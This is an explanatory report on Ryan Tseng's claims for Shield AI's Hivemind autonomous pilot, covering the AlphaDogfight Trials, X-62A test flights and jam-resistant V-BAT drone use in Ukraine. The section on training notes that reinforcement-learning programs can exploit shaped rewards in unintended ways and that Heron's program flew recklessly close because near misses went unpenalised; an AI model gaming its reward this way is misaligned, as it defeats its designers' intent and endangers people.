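# Ryan Tseng's claims for Hivemind, Shield AI's software for flying military aircraft

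## Who Ryan Tseng is and what he means by an AI pilot

Ryan Tseng is an engineer and entrepreneur who founded Shield AI, a defence company in San Diego, in 2015 with his brother Brandon Tseng and the engineer Andrew Reiter. He ran the company as chief executive for ten years and became its president in May 2025. Shield AI builds drones, but its larger ambition is Hivemind, a program that flies an aircraft and carries out its mission without a remote operator. The company calls such software an "AI pilot" and says it is building the best one in the world. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Shield AI had raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $12.7 billion.

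Tseng's case for Hivemind rests mostly on the claims that it can fight in a jet, that it can fly where an enemy has jammed satellite navigation and radio, and that engineers can move it quickly from one aircraft to another.

### From wireless charging to defence

Tseng started his first company, WiPower, straight after his first degree. It worked on wireless charging, and the chipmaker Qualcomm bought it in 2010, according to Beltran (2024), in *$2.8 billion startup cofounded by Navy SEAL to buy Australian firm*. Tseng ran Qualcomm's wireless-charging group for about four years, then left to look for work he cared about more. He tells the story at length in *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), the transcript of a June 2025 interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

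Ryan's brother Brandon, a former Navy SEAL, had the idea for Shield AI. He wanted to use what engineers were learning from self-driving cars to protect soldiers and civilians. Ryan admired the mission but thought it "a dumb business". He told Brandon to ask a hundred strangers how real the problem was, and Brandon agreed on condition that Ryan came too. Ryan was won over when he learned that, to clear a building, one soldier has to go through the door first without knowing who is on the other side.

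Investors took longer to persuade. The first firm offer was $5 million, on the condition that the company drop its military purpose. The founders turned it down, Reiter most emphatically, and waited another year before they got $800,000.

Shield AI (2025) announced in March that Gary Steele, who had run the software companies Proofpoint and Splunk, would replace Tseng as chief executive on 13 May. Tseng said the company needed somebody with more experience in software and in growing large organisations. The year before, the propeller of a Shield AI drone had cut off the tips of a US Navy serviceman's fingers, and many customers had delayed purchases during the investigation. Tseng told Mathews (2025), in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*, that the accident had no bearing on his decision to step down. Peter Levine, an investor who sits on the board, also said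 that nobody had pushed Tseng out. Both men have an obvious interest in saying so, though Mathews reported nothing that contradicts them.

Tseng's new job affects how much weight his statements can bear, because he now deals with the people who decide whether to buy Hivemind. The company's announcement put him in charge of relations with senior defence officials, at home and abroad, and with aerospace firms. His title also causes some confusion, because Brandon has been president too, and reporters often quote "Shield AI president Tseng". The brothers make similar claims in different words, so it is easy to credit one with the other's.

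### Why the software started indoors

Shield AI's first product was the Nova, a quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) that flew into buildings ahead of soldiers and searched them. Concrete blocks satellite signals and radio, so the drone had to navigate and make decisions on its own. At CSIS, Tseng called the inside of a building "a small version of an EW battlefield". EW is electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to jam or deceive an enemy's navigation, communications and sensors.

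GPS is an easy target. A receiver works out its position from the timing of signals sent by satellites, and those signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. A transmitter on the same frequency can drown them out over a wide area. Tseng's picture of this is people turning microwave ovens inside out and blasting them at the sky. An enemy can also broadcast false signals, so that the receiver computes a position that is wrong. Soldiers and engineers call a place GPS-denied if satellite navigation there is jammed, falsified or blocked. (Many company documents say GNSS, the general term for GPS and its Russian, Chinese and European counterparts.)

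A place is communications-denied if the radio link between the aircraft and its operator is lost, and the link is degraded if it works only intermittently. Losing the link is a different problem from losing GPS. A remotely piloted drone that loses GPS still has a pilot, who may no longer know where the drone is. If it loses the link instead, its navigation system may still give its exact position, but the pilot can't send it commands.

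The comparison between a building and a battlefield holds up to a point, because the software has to do without the same two signals in both. But a drone in a room can judge its movement by the nearby walls and corners, while a plane high above cloud or open sea has few such landmarks. And unlike a wall, an enemy's jamming crew can change frequency or move closer when its first attempt fails. Success indoors suggested that the approach might work outdoors, but the company still had to show that it did.

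### Climbing the "aviation food chain"

Shield AI started with quadcopters partly because, as Tseng said at CSIS, "nobody would give us the keys to a jet" in 2015. The brothers planned to write one core of software for small drones and then move it to larger and more important aircraft, which they called climbing the aviation food chain. Cushman reports in *Shield AI pushes autonomy industry forward* that, according to the company, special operations forces have used the Nova in combat since 2018.

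Shield AI then made much of its next progress by buying two companies. Martin UAV made the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that takes off and lands vertically, and Heron Systems made software that had won a simulated dogfighting contest. Ryan Tseng dated both purchases to 2020. In Booz Allen's *Shield AI's Brandon Tseng Discusses AI-Powered Autonomy at Tactical Edge*, his brother Brandon dated them to 2021, called them the company's boldest bet, and said he had always assumed the company would progress "organically". The purchases also had a commercial motive. Ryan Tseng told Mathews that the Pentagon's budget for quadcopters was relatively small.

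The story of a single "AI backbone" growing from quadcopters to fighters needs a qualification, because Heron, which Shield AI bought, had developed its jet software separately. Heron used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes. Shield AI later took part in flights of a modified F-16 under AI control, and the expertise behind them came at least partly from Heron.

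Tseng's stated goal is "hyper intelligent AI on every vehicle or weapon in the arsenal". He acknowledged at CSIS that this was a long way off, and said that much of the work in 2025 went into recovering what GPS used to provide, the vehicle's position and the time. When his interviewer raised the Chinese New Year displays in which thousands of drones form pictures in the sky, Tseng replied that these are far easier with GPS, since each drone can follow a programmed path. He added that very little of what militaries had deployed was entirely independent of GPS.

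### How Hivemind flies an aircraft

Hivemind runs as a loop on a computer aboard the aircraft. The fullest public description of it is Shield AI's *The Critical Role of Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2024), by Willy Logan, one of the company's engineering directors.

The loop begins with sensing. Depending on the aircraft, the sensors may include ordinary and infrared cameras, radar, a satellite receiver, and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. The software converts their output into standard messages so that developers don't have to rewrite later stages for each new camera.

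Next it estimates the aircraft's position, speed and orientation. Hivemind does this with a factor graph instead of the usual Kalman filter, which keeps one running estimate and corrects it with each new measurement. With a factor graph, the computer stores a chain of past positions and the measurements that connect them, then solves for the set of positions that fits all the measurements with the least total error. If a drone returns to a corridor it passed two minutes earlier, recognising the corridor adds a constraint that lets the software correct the whole track in between as well as the current position. Logan writes that Shield AI first developed this estimator for the second version of the Nova, so at least one important component did move from a small drone to more advanced aircraft.

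After working out the aircraft's position, the software detects and tracks objects around it and builds a map of terrain, obstacles, air defences and restricted airspace. A planning stage compares the map with the mission's objectives and chooses what to do, and a final stage steers the aircraft and operates its cameras or other equipment. Burtness (2023) says in *Delivering Hivemind* that this loop repeats hundreds of times per second.

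Several aircraft can combine what they have found in a shared map. Nathan Michael, the company's chief technology officer, explained in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Hivemind Working Toward Resilient Intelligent Teams* that no one aircraft acts as the hub. If the radios fail, each aircraft continues alone, and they resume coordinating when contact returns.

Not all of this is AI in the sense most people now use the word. Burtness describes tested software modules that use AI "in key areas". Recognising objects relies on machine learning, while estimating position with a factor graph is a kind of mathematical optimisation long used in robotics. Michael uses "AI pilot" more narrowly than the company does in its advertising, to mean only the part of Hivemind that runs on the aircraft. Hivemind also includes the operator's controls and the tools engineers use to build and test the software.

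An autopilot does much less than an AI pilot. In an interview that Shield AI (2019) published, Reiter described a scale of autonomy that starts with keeping a drone stable. The next level is flying between points that a person has chosen. At the top, the aircraft picks its own destinations to achieve a larger goal, such as searching an area. Autopilots cover the lower levels, and Hivemind, which can give directions to an existing autopilot, is meant for the top one. On a September 2025 panel, AFA's *Accelerating Decision Superiority* (2025), Tseng argued for a similar separation, isolating the flight-critical systems, which authorities can certify, from the more complex autonomy to limit the harm that a bad decision can do.

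In remote piloting, a person perceives and decides over a radio link, so the aircraft can be no more reliable than the link. Michael said Hivemind uses a link, GPS and an operator's instructions if it has them, but does not need them. His example was a Nova in a tunnel under Gaza. It soon loses contact, explores by itself and, when the battery runs low, does what the operator specified beforehand, which is probably to return to where it started. Burtness writes that people supply the intent and can "always" give the aircraft a new task, but they can do that only while some link survives. Without one, as can happen deep in a tunnel or under heavy jamming, the only human control is what the operator decided before take-off.

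### Who called it the world's best

The phrase "world's best AI pilot" comes mainly from the company and Brandon Tseng, but Ryan Tseng has used it too. In October 2023 Shield AI (2023) announced a product that lets several V-BATs work as a team, and quoted him as saying that the company had spent almost nine years "building the world's best AI pilot". He also called rules-based software "too dumb" for swarms. The quotation was prepared for a press release whose first line also used the slogan. In the much longer CSIS conversation, he talked about AI pilots without ranking them.

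Brandon has used the phrase more freely. He used it with Beltran in April 2024, and a month later he explained it to Struta (2024) as "the best self-driving technology for defense aviation". He added that Shield AI was the only company in the world whose software could fly aircraft without GPS, communications or a remote pilot. If that were true, "best" would mean little, because Shield AI would have no competitors. By October 2024 he spoke of the work as finished, saying "We built the world's best AI pilot" in an interview that Shield AI (2024) reposted.

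The company used the phrase before the October 2023 release, in a headline about a funding round. The announcement of Steele's appointment used the more sober "state-of-the-art autonomy software", but a company release in Seapower Magazine's *Shield AI and Kraken Technology Group demonstrate Hivemind-enabled autonomous maritime teaming* (2026) returned to the phrase in the plural, "world's best AI pilots".

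An older Shield AI product page, *World's Best AI Pilot*, offers some evidence for the title: Heron's dogfighting victory, an award for the most capable indoor drone in a US-Israeli competition, and an Air Force contract. The two competitions compared rival systems, but on very different skills, and the contract is not a comparison.

### What "best" could mean

Tseng came closest to a definition at CSIS, where he said that good autonomy software has to combine performance, assurance and speed. It must do the mission well, be airworthy and secure against hackers, and be quick for engineers to change and return to service, ideally within 24 hours. All three requirements can be made measurable.

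The most dramatic is winning fights against human pilots or other programs. A win rate means little without the conditions of the contest, such as which weapons each side had, how much the software knew about its opponent, and whether the aircraft were real or simulated.

The natural measure for flight under jamming is the share of all attempted missions that are completed. In June 2026 Tseng told Trimble, in *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, that munitions using Hivemind hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts, while jamming had pushed GPS-guided ones below 5%. If these figures are right, the gain is very large. But the data are the company's own, and the report gives neither the number of shots nor the conditions. In his quoted words, Tseng also attributed the 75% only to "the best autonomous weapons", which may be well above the average.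 And the comparison is with weapons that depend on GPS, so it doesn't show how Hivemind performs against a competitor's software built for the same jamming.

Porting time, the time engineers need to adapt the software to a new aircraft, depends on whether the endpoint is a first demonstration flight or the point when a military trusts the aircraft in routine service, which can come much later. Shield AI promises AI pilots in "days not months" on its current product page, *Hivemind*, but doesn't say which endpoint it means.

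Calculating a useful accident rate requires a count of flight hours and a way to separate software faults from faults in the aircraft and its handling. The Navy serviceman was hurt when he grabbed a V-BAT that had tipped over. According to Mathews, the investigators criticised Shield AI's emergency instructions and training. Those are serious criticisms of the company's safety practice, but they are little help in judging how well Hivemind flies.

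The only direct way to test whether Hivemind is the "best" is to run it and rival programs on the same aircraft, with the same mission and the same jamming. The US Air Force is in a good position to do this. In February 2026, it chose Shield AI to supply software for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters (Singsit, 2026, *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider*). The choice shows that a demanding customer thought Hivemind good enough to include, but not that it beat the alternatives.

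## From a simulated dogfight to a real F-16

The best-known evidence that an AI pilot can fight in a jet is a simulated dogfight in August 2020, when a program by Heron Systems, a small Maryland firm, beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. Shield AI bought Heron the next year, and its software flew a real F-16 in December 2022. In 2023 the same test aircraft fought mock dogfights against a human pilot. The military published less about who won as the tests became more realistic.

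### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Heron's victory came in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. The trials were held to prepare for a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). ACE aims to let software handle close-in fighting while the pilot manages the wider battle, which pilots will accept only if they trust the software. ACE uses the dogfight, a fight between aircraft within sight of each other, as its test problem. DARPA first wanted to know whether a program could learn to dogfight at all.

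The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and hosted the contest. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the laboratory's account of it. Eight teams took part: Heron, Lockheed Martin, Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They began preparing in September 2019 for the final, which APL streamed online over three days in August 2020.

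Each program flew a simulated F-16 and could move the controls 50 times per simulated second. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules from the viewpoint of Lockheed's team. Two aircraft fought with guns only, for up to 300 seconds. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone extending from the attacker's nose. The damage per second at a distance of *d* feet was (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, which fell from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or if it dropped below 1,000 feet. The programs only had to point the aircraft at the opponent, whereas a pilot firing a real cannon has to aim ahead of a moving target because shells take time to arrive.

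The programs also had far more information than a pilot normally has, because at every step the simulator gave each one its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health.

On the last day, Heron beat Aurora 17–2 in the semifinal and Lockheed 16–4 in the final. It then faced a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, known only by his call sign, "Banger", who flew in a virtual-reality headset. They fought five times, each time starting with neither aircraft at an advantage. Heron's program usually turned straight towards him and shot him as the two aircraft met. Between rounds he said, "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working" (Pressman, 2020, *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*). In the fifth fight he survived the first passes by manoeuvring violently, but still lost.

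### How the program learned to fight

Heron trained its program by reinforcement learning. At each moment the program receives a description of the situation, chooses how to move the stick, rudder and throttle, and receives a numerical reward. Over many simulated fights it adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to increase the total reward it can expect. If a particular turn tends to lead to damage on the opponent, the program comes to use it more often, without anyone having to program that turn.

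An untrained program hardly ever earns a reward, because an aircraft flying more or less at random will almost never get its nose within a degree of the enemy. The program therefore has little to learn from. Lockheed's engineers added smaller rewards along the way, for instance for getting behind the opponent, a technique called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues warn that a program can learn to collect such rewards in ways its designers never intended. Engineers can also make rewards easier to earn by starting the program against easy opponents and gradually introducing harder ones.

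A program can get harder opponents by fighting versions of itself, a method called self-play. APL used it to train the best of the sparring partners it gave to the teams. It kept a library of old versions and had the newest one fight them, choosing the stronger ones more often. Once the newest version won often enough, APL added a copy to the library and continued training. The variety matters because a program that trains against one opponent may learn only that opponent's weaknesses.

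Heron kept the details of its system proprietary, but described it as "multi-agent deep reinforcement learning". "Deep" means that the policy is a neural network, and "multi-agent" means that several programs learn in the same simulated world. Heron's engineers also replayed the program's flights and held debriefings with a subcontractor to find faults, according to Janes' *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*. The programs improved quickly. Ben Bell, who co-led the project, recalled that a week before the first trial they "were not very good at flying at all".

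A program trained this way gets good at whatever the simulator scores. The scoring that Pope and colleagues describe had no penalty for near misses, so Heron's program did not learn to avoid them. It sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* (2020).

### What 5–0 shows

Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, qualified the result in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), saying that the program had beaten a human "in this limited environment". DeMay and colleagues name "perfect state information" as one of that environment's unrealistic features. APL tried to be fair to Banger by giving him a display of his opponent's range, closing speed and relative height, but he had to read it while flying, whereas the program took in the exact numbers 50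 times a second.

Fighter pilots had a different complaint, about the head-on attacks. In training, US pilots may not fire guns at an aircraft coming towards them, because the two could easily collide. A Navy squadron commander explained in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* that most pilots therefore never get into the habit of taking such shots. Banger's training had thus given him little reason to expect or use Heron's favourite tactic.

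The simulation also helped Banger in one way. In the last fight both aircraft turned at 9 g, nine times the force of gravity, for a long stretch. In a real jet he would have had to strain every muscle in his legs and abdomen to stay conscious, but in the simulator he felt none of that force. The commander was impressed by how well the program aimed and how little speed it wasted, and said he was ready to "invite AI into the cockpit". Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator, credited the program with "superhuman aiming ability" in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

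Five fights are also very few. If the program has the same chance *p* of losing each fight and the fights are independent, its chance of winning five in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.45. At 95% confidence, the score is therefore compatible with a program that would lose up to about 45% of such fights. But the fights weren't really independent, because Banger had watched the earlier rounds and changed his tactics as he went.

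I would not lean too hard on that 45%, because the score leaves out how one-sided the fights were.

The Navy commander counted 15 valid shots by Heron's program and none by Banger, so the program was probably much better than him under those rules. It is harder to tell how it would have done against other pilots.

Lockheed's program, which lost 16–4 to Heron, also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. This suggests that the rules suited software in general. Heron's record against other programs, 213 kills to 16 deaths by the Center for Public Integrity's count, is better evidence of its superiority.

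### The purchase of Heron

Shield AI (2021) announced the purchase on 22 July 2021, eleven months after the final. Ryan Tseng later recalled, wrongly, that it happened in 2020. The company said it had gained expertise in reinforcement learning and AI engineering. Tseng called Heron's program "the most advanced AI-pilot for fighter aircraft in the United States" and wanted to see it in Next Generation Air Dominance, the Air Force's plan for a new fighter. In a separate statement, Brandon Tseng predicted that "inferior AI-pilots will be quickly destroyed".

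Heron's general manager, Brett Darcey, said that Shield AI offered the scale to get the program into real aircraft sooner. Heron was known for the program's performance in a simulator, and the program was not yet in real aircraft.

### The first flights, December 2022

The real aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft, and an upgrade let AI programs control it within set safety limits. DARPA had planned to try the software on small aircraft first, but skipped that stage and saved a year or more.

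Between 1 and 16 December 2022, AI programs flew the X-62A on 12 test flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory's own programs flew practice fights beyond the range a pilot can see, and the ACE programs flew practice dogfights. Every opponent was simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists four developers whose dogfighting programs flew: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL. Shield AI's software therefore flew only some of the 12 flights.

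A safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations.

### How Shield AI prepared its software

Chris Graham, a machine-learning engineer at Shield AI, describes the company's side of the work in its case study *Autonomy for the World*. The programs trained around the clock in a league, fighting millions of simulated dogfights a day, and the best programs faced steadily stronger opponents. Fighter pilots helped set the training goals and judge the results.

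A program then had to pass tests first in a detailed simulation, then on real aircraft hardware on the ground, and finally in the air under supervision. To be ready for flight, it was expected to kill its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it began as the attacker, and to die in fewer than 10% of those it began as the defender. Engineers also looked at how smoothly it flew and how accurately it used its gun.

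These percentages are targets, and Graham does not say how the programs scored in the air or how good the opponents were. A program that wins 90% of the fights it starts with an advantage may do much worse from an even start.

The safety limits were much stricter than in the AlphaDogfight Trials. The X-62A had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft, or the crew would call off the fight. The simulator had allowed programs to fly as low as 1,000 feet and had set no minimum distance between aircraft.

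On early flights, the test pilots found that the program rushed at its target when trying to get a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to the distance remaining. Engineers built the rule into the training, and Graham reports that later flights were safer and more precise. The flights were meant to catch problems like this, because a simulator that doesn't penalise a reckless approach doesn't train the program to avoid one.

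### Against a human pilot, September 2023

The X-62A made 21 flights for ACE between December 2022 and September 2023, while engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software. It first flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reported for the Air Force that the team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

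Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off at any time, but they never had to during the dogfights. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024) reports that a speaker in DARPA's video about the tests said the programs had broken none of the training rules. That was progress, because the program that beat Banger hadn't been trained to follow such rules.

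Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reported that officials withheld the win–loss ratios for "national security reasons". Hefron said that the programs "performed well" and that the purpose had been to show that the military could test them safely. That is a reasonable purpose for a first test, but without the ratios outsiders can't check whether the software fights better than a human in the air.

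Brandon Tseng, not Ryan, told The War Zone in April 2024, "We win 99.9% of engagements with our fighter jet AI pilot." He didn't say whether the engagements were real or simulated, but they were almost certainly simulated. A 99.9% win rate means one loss in a thousand fights. The X-62A had flown 21 times for ACE by September 2023 and made only about two dozen more dogfighting flights by the following May. To reach a thousand fights, it would have needed more than 20 per flight, all using Shield AI's software.

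The military's pilots were more interested in safety than in the score. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said there was still no civil or military way to certify machine learning for systems that keep an aircraft flying. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, thought anyone who saw the project as being about dogfights had missed the point. He saw dogfighting as a hard problem that let the school start testing AI in the air, and thought the lessons would apply to any other task.

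### The Air Force secretary's flight

On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat of the X-62A during a test flight. Neither he nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls, according to Hatch and Kozaitis in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. A real aircraft played the "simulated threat" they mention. Copp, who watched the flight for the Associated Press, describes it in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard…* (2024) as a crewed F-16 that came within 1,000 feet of the X-62A as the two jets twisted and looped.

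Kendall said afterwards that he had seen enough to trust the software to decide whether to fire weapons, but that humans would always oversee their use. Copp reported that some versions were already beating human pilots, but named no source and gave no scores. Shield AI told The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024) that it was "one of the companies" whose programs flew the jet with Kendall aboard, so the flight was not its work alone.

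### Did Shield AI meet its goals?

At CSIS in June 2025, Ryan Tseng said that after buying Heron, Shield AI aimed to fly an F-16 with an AI pilot by 2022 and to hold a live dogfight between a human and an AI in 2023. He said it had met both goals.

DARPA's record supports Tseng's first claim. It lists Shield AI among the developers whose software flew the X-62A in December 2022.

The second goal is harder to credit to the company. DARPA and the Air Force confirm that the dogfights took place in 2023, but they did not say in their announcements whose software was flying. Kohler lists Shield AI as one of five industrial partners, with Calspan, Cubic, EpiSci and Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works. Shield AI says that its own flight testing included dogfights against a crewed F-16, but gives no dates for them. Its software quite likely took part in September 2023, and the joint team certainly met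 the goal, but the aircraft, the safety pilots and much of the engineering came from others.

Tseng also said that the programme, "including Shield AI", had been one of four finalists for the Collier Trophy, an annual American award for achievement in aviation and space. The Air Force listed the Test Pilot School and DARPA as finalists for the 2023 trophy for the work of the whole ACE team, but they did not win.

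### Finding the enemy with its own sensors

*X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) reports that in April 2026 AI programs used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards an airborne target and intercept it. In the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, Heron's program did not have to locate its opponent from sensor data, because the simulator gave it the opponent's position.

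In a second project that month, the school installed an AI program from an outside developer it did not name and tested stronger rules to keep the aircraft within limits set by its users. The next upgrade will add a radar. Radars and infrared sensors can both lose a target or measure its position incorrectly, so future tests should show how well these programs fight with incomplete or wrong information.

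## Flying without GPS or a reliable radio link

Ryan Tseng's best evidence that Hivemind can fly through jamming comes from Ukraine. In 2024 the V-BAT, Shield AI's $1 million reconnaissance drone, found a Russian air-defence system there, which Ukrainian forces then destroyed with rockets. Ukrainian testers and documents support much of his account. But the V-BAT has also crashed often while Shield AI itself was operating it, and a former employee accuses the company of hiding the drone's faults from customers.

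### How an aircraft finds its position without GPS

An aircraft that loses GPS can still track its movement with its inertial unit. The computer adds up the measured accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get the distance travelled from the last known position. Jamming can't affect this, because the unit doesn't depend on any outside signal.

Small errors grow quickly. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds. If *a* is 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the position is wrong by 18 metres after one minute and by 1,800 metres after ten. An error of just 0.06 degrees in the software's estimate of which way is level is enough to cause this, because the software then counts a small part of gravity as sideways acceleration. Better sensors drift more slowly, but their errors still build up, and a V-BAT can stay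 up for about 12 hours.

The aircraft therefore needs an outside reference to check its position. Tseng told CSIS that engineers use ordinary and thermal cameras, radio signals, star cameras and magnetometers alongside inertial units. A downward-facing camera photographs the ground, and the software tries to match the image to a stored map. A good match removes the error that has built up since the last one. Star cameras need a clear view of the sky. A magnetometer works in any weather, but used as a compass it gives only a heading. Hivemind's factor graph can combine whatever measurements are available.

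Tseng said there are "eight big conditions" and that a camera looking at the ground works in one of them. He didn't list the eight, but he had just named cloud, darkness and open sea as problems. Each is either present or absent, which makes eight combinations, and only a clear day over land avoids all three. If that is what he meant, "one in eight" is a count of situations, not a share of flying time.

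Navigating with such cameras is easier in Ukraine than in the western Pacific, because most of the flying in Ukraine is over land. A Shield AI representative told Janes that V-BATs had also flown over the Black Sea, but *Shield AI's V-BAT UAS operational in Ukraine since August 2024* (Rozouvan, 2025) gives no details of how they navigated there.

### The flight that went the wrong way

Shield AI first sent V-BATs to Ukraine near the start of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Tseng said they failed because they weren't ready for electronic warfare. Nathan Michael, the chief technology officer, told Mathews that those aircraft didn't have Hivemind on board, so their failure isn't evidence against the software. Engineers then spent about eight months putting Hivemind on the V-BAT.

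The company tried again in 2024. Ukrainian forces had told its engineers to expect GPS up to about 200 feet, where Ukraine's own jammers, used against Russian attacks, would start to block it. The engineers therefore designed the V-BAT to take off with GPS and switch to another way of navigating at that height. But the aircraft lost GPS at about two feet. It took off anyway and flew some 60 kilometres in the wrong direction, while Ukrainians and Shield AI staff chased it with a laptop, trying to work out where it was. They eventually found it circling and landed it in a sunflower field.

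Tseng said the team changed the software within 24 hours, planned the operation again and flew it successfully. He uses the story to argue for fast updates, and it is a good argument, but somebody had also skipped a test or got one wrong. The engineers had a reasonable estimate of where GPS would disappear, but the aircraft had no safe response if the estimate was off. A simulation that cut GPS at various heights, including just above the ground, would probably have caught the fault.

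### The tests near Kyiv and the strike near Dnipro

The best independent evidence comes from a test range west of Kyiv. The Wall Street Journal's *American Drone Startup Notches Rare Victory in Ukraine* (Somerville, 2024) describes two days in which seven jammers ran at full power to bring down a V-BAT. It kept flying, according to Ukrainian testers and a Ukrainian military document. Mathews also saw Ukrainian documents that recorded a success, and Defense One obtained a Ukrainian military report from June 2024 that did too (*US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW*, 2024). These may all be the same document, and none of the outlets published it, so outsiders don't know how strong the jamming was or how accurately the drone navigated.

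Brandon Tseng told Defense One that the V-BAT had flown within 1,000 metres of the jammers. He also said that sceptics in NATO and the United States were still unconvinced, and insisted on a trial against the enemy.

That trial took place near Dnipro in August. By Brandon's account, Ukrainian special operators launched the V-BAT about 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it 100 kilometres past the front, where it found SA-11 (Buk) missile launchers. The Ukrainians then called in HIMARS, an American rocket system. Ryan said the strike destroyed one air-defence asset worth about $100 million, while the company's representative told Janes that it destroyed several systems. Somerville mentions one system and credits the story of the strike to Brandon.

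Ukrainian support is good for the test and thinner for the strike. Mathews writes that the documents she saw recorded the August mission as a success too. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Kord, who had tested the V-BAT, told Somerville it "feels like a good drone for battle" and that many drones fail the same test. Neither Somerville nor Defense One mentions the wrong-way flight, which Ryan Tseng described the following June. (He dated the Journal's report to August 2024, but that was the month of the mission. The report appeared on 31 October.)

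Finding a target is harder than staying on course. The software calculates the target's coordinates from the aircraft's position and the exact direction of its camera, so errors in either carry over into the result. At five kilometres, a one-degree error in the camera's direction shifts the coordinates by almost 90 metres. Ryan Tseng said the V-BAT produced coordinates good enough to fire at without GPS, and a successful strike supports his claim. But Brandon said the rockets carried airburst warheads, which spread fragments over an area, so the strike doesn't show that the coordinates were accurate to within a few metres.

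Some radio link almost certainly survived, because the V-BAT had to report the launchers' position before they moved. Ryan Tseng told CSIS that communications were "heavily contested", which is weaker than saying there were none, and Somerville wrote that "most radios" wouldn't work. Brandon told Congress, in testimony that Shield AI (2024) published, that the mission took place "while GPS and communications were jammed".

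In *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft* (August 2026), Brandon Tseng said Ukraine had forced the company to design for "zero dependency on connectivity". That requirement is sensible for flying, but it can't cover all of a spotter's job, because a target's position is useless until it reaches somebody who can fire. Shield AI has also improved the link. A newer V-BAT has satellite communications that let operators control it from far away, according to Militarnyi's *Shield AI Upgrades V-BAT Drone with Extended Flight Range* (2025). The Ukrainian outlet adds that Ukraine's forces actively use the drone.

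### How many missions?

Ryan Tseng told CSIS in June 2025 that V-BATs had flown more than 170 sorties in the war and that none had GPS at any point. In December, though, Mathews reported that the company counted more than 35 missions and more than 200 Russian targets identified in 2025.

Both counts could be right. Shield AI (2025) announced in April that it had passed 130 sorties, including training for operators as well as support for real operations. A sortie is a single flight, and one mission may need several. In April 2025, for instance, a V-BAT spent two days finding two Russian military headquarters and barracks south of Zaporizhzhia. It can fly for about 13 hours, so it must have landed at least once.

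Even so, 35 missions in a year suggests that many of the 170 sorties were for training or testing. The total is therefore weaker evidence of success in combat, although a training flight under jamming still tests the navigation. Tseng said that "many" sorties had ended in successful strikes, but he didn't say how many, or how many V-BATs turned back, got lost or were shot down. Without those figures, the success rate can't be calculated.

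Ukraine's demand for the V-BAT is informative because its forces had seen so many American drones fail. Somerville reported that they asked for more than 200. By December 2025 Shield AI had sent just over 16, most of them bought by European allies. At least part of the gap is due to funding, since the United States or other NATO members would have had to pay.

### The 75% hit rate

The hit rates that Tseng gave Trimble in June 2026, at least 75% with Hivemind and under 5% with GPS guidance, are for munitions, not the V-BAT. At 5%, an army would need an average of 20 weapons per hit, compared with about 1.3 at 75%. The sample size is missing, so the precision of these rates is unknown. If the 75% came from 15 hits in 20 shots, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 91%, still far above 5%.

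Whether the hit rate includes munitions lost on the way matters more. If an army launches 100 munitions, 40 go down on the way, and 45 of the remaining 60 hit, the hit rate is 75% of those that arrived but 45% of those launched. Tseng gave the figure as a "Pk", or probability of kill. Trimble's report doesn't specify which of these two methods produced it, or whether the same method was used for the GPS-guided weapons.

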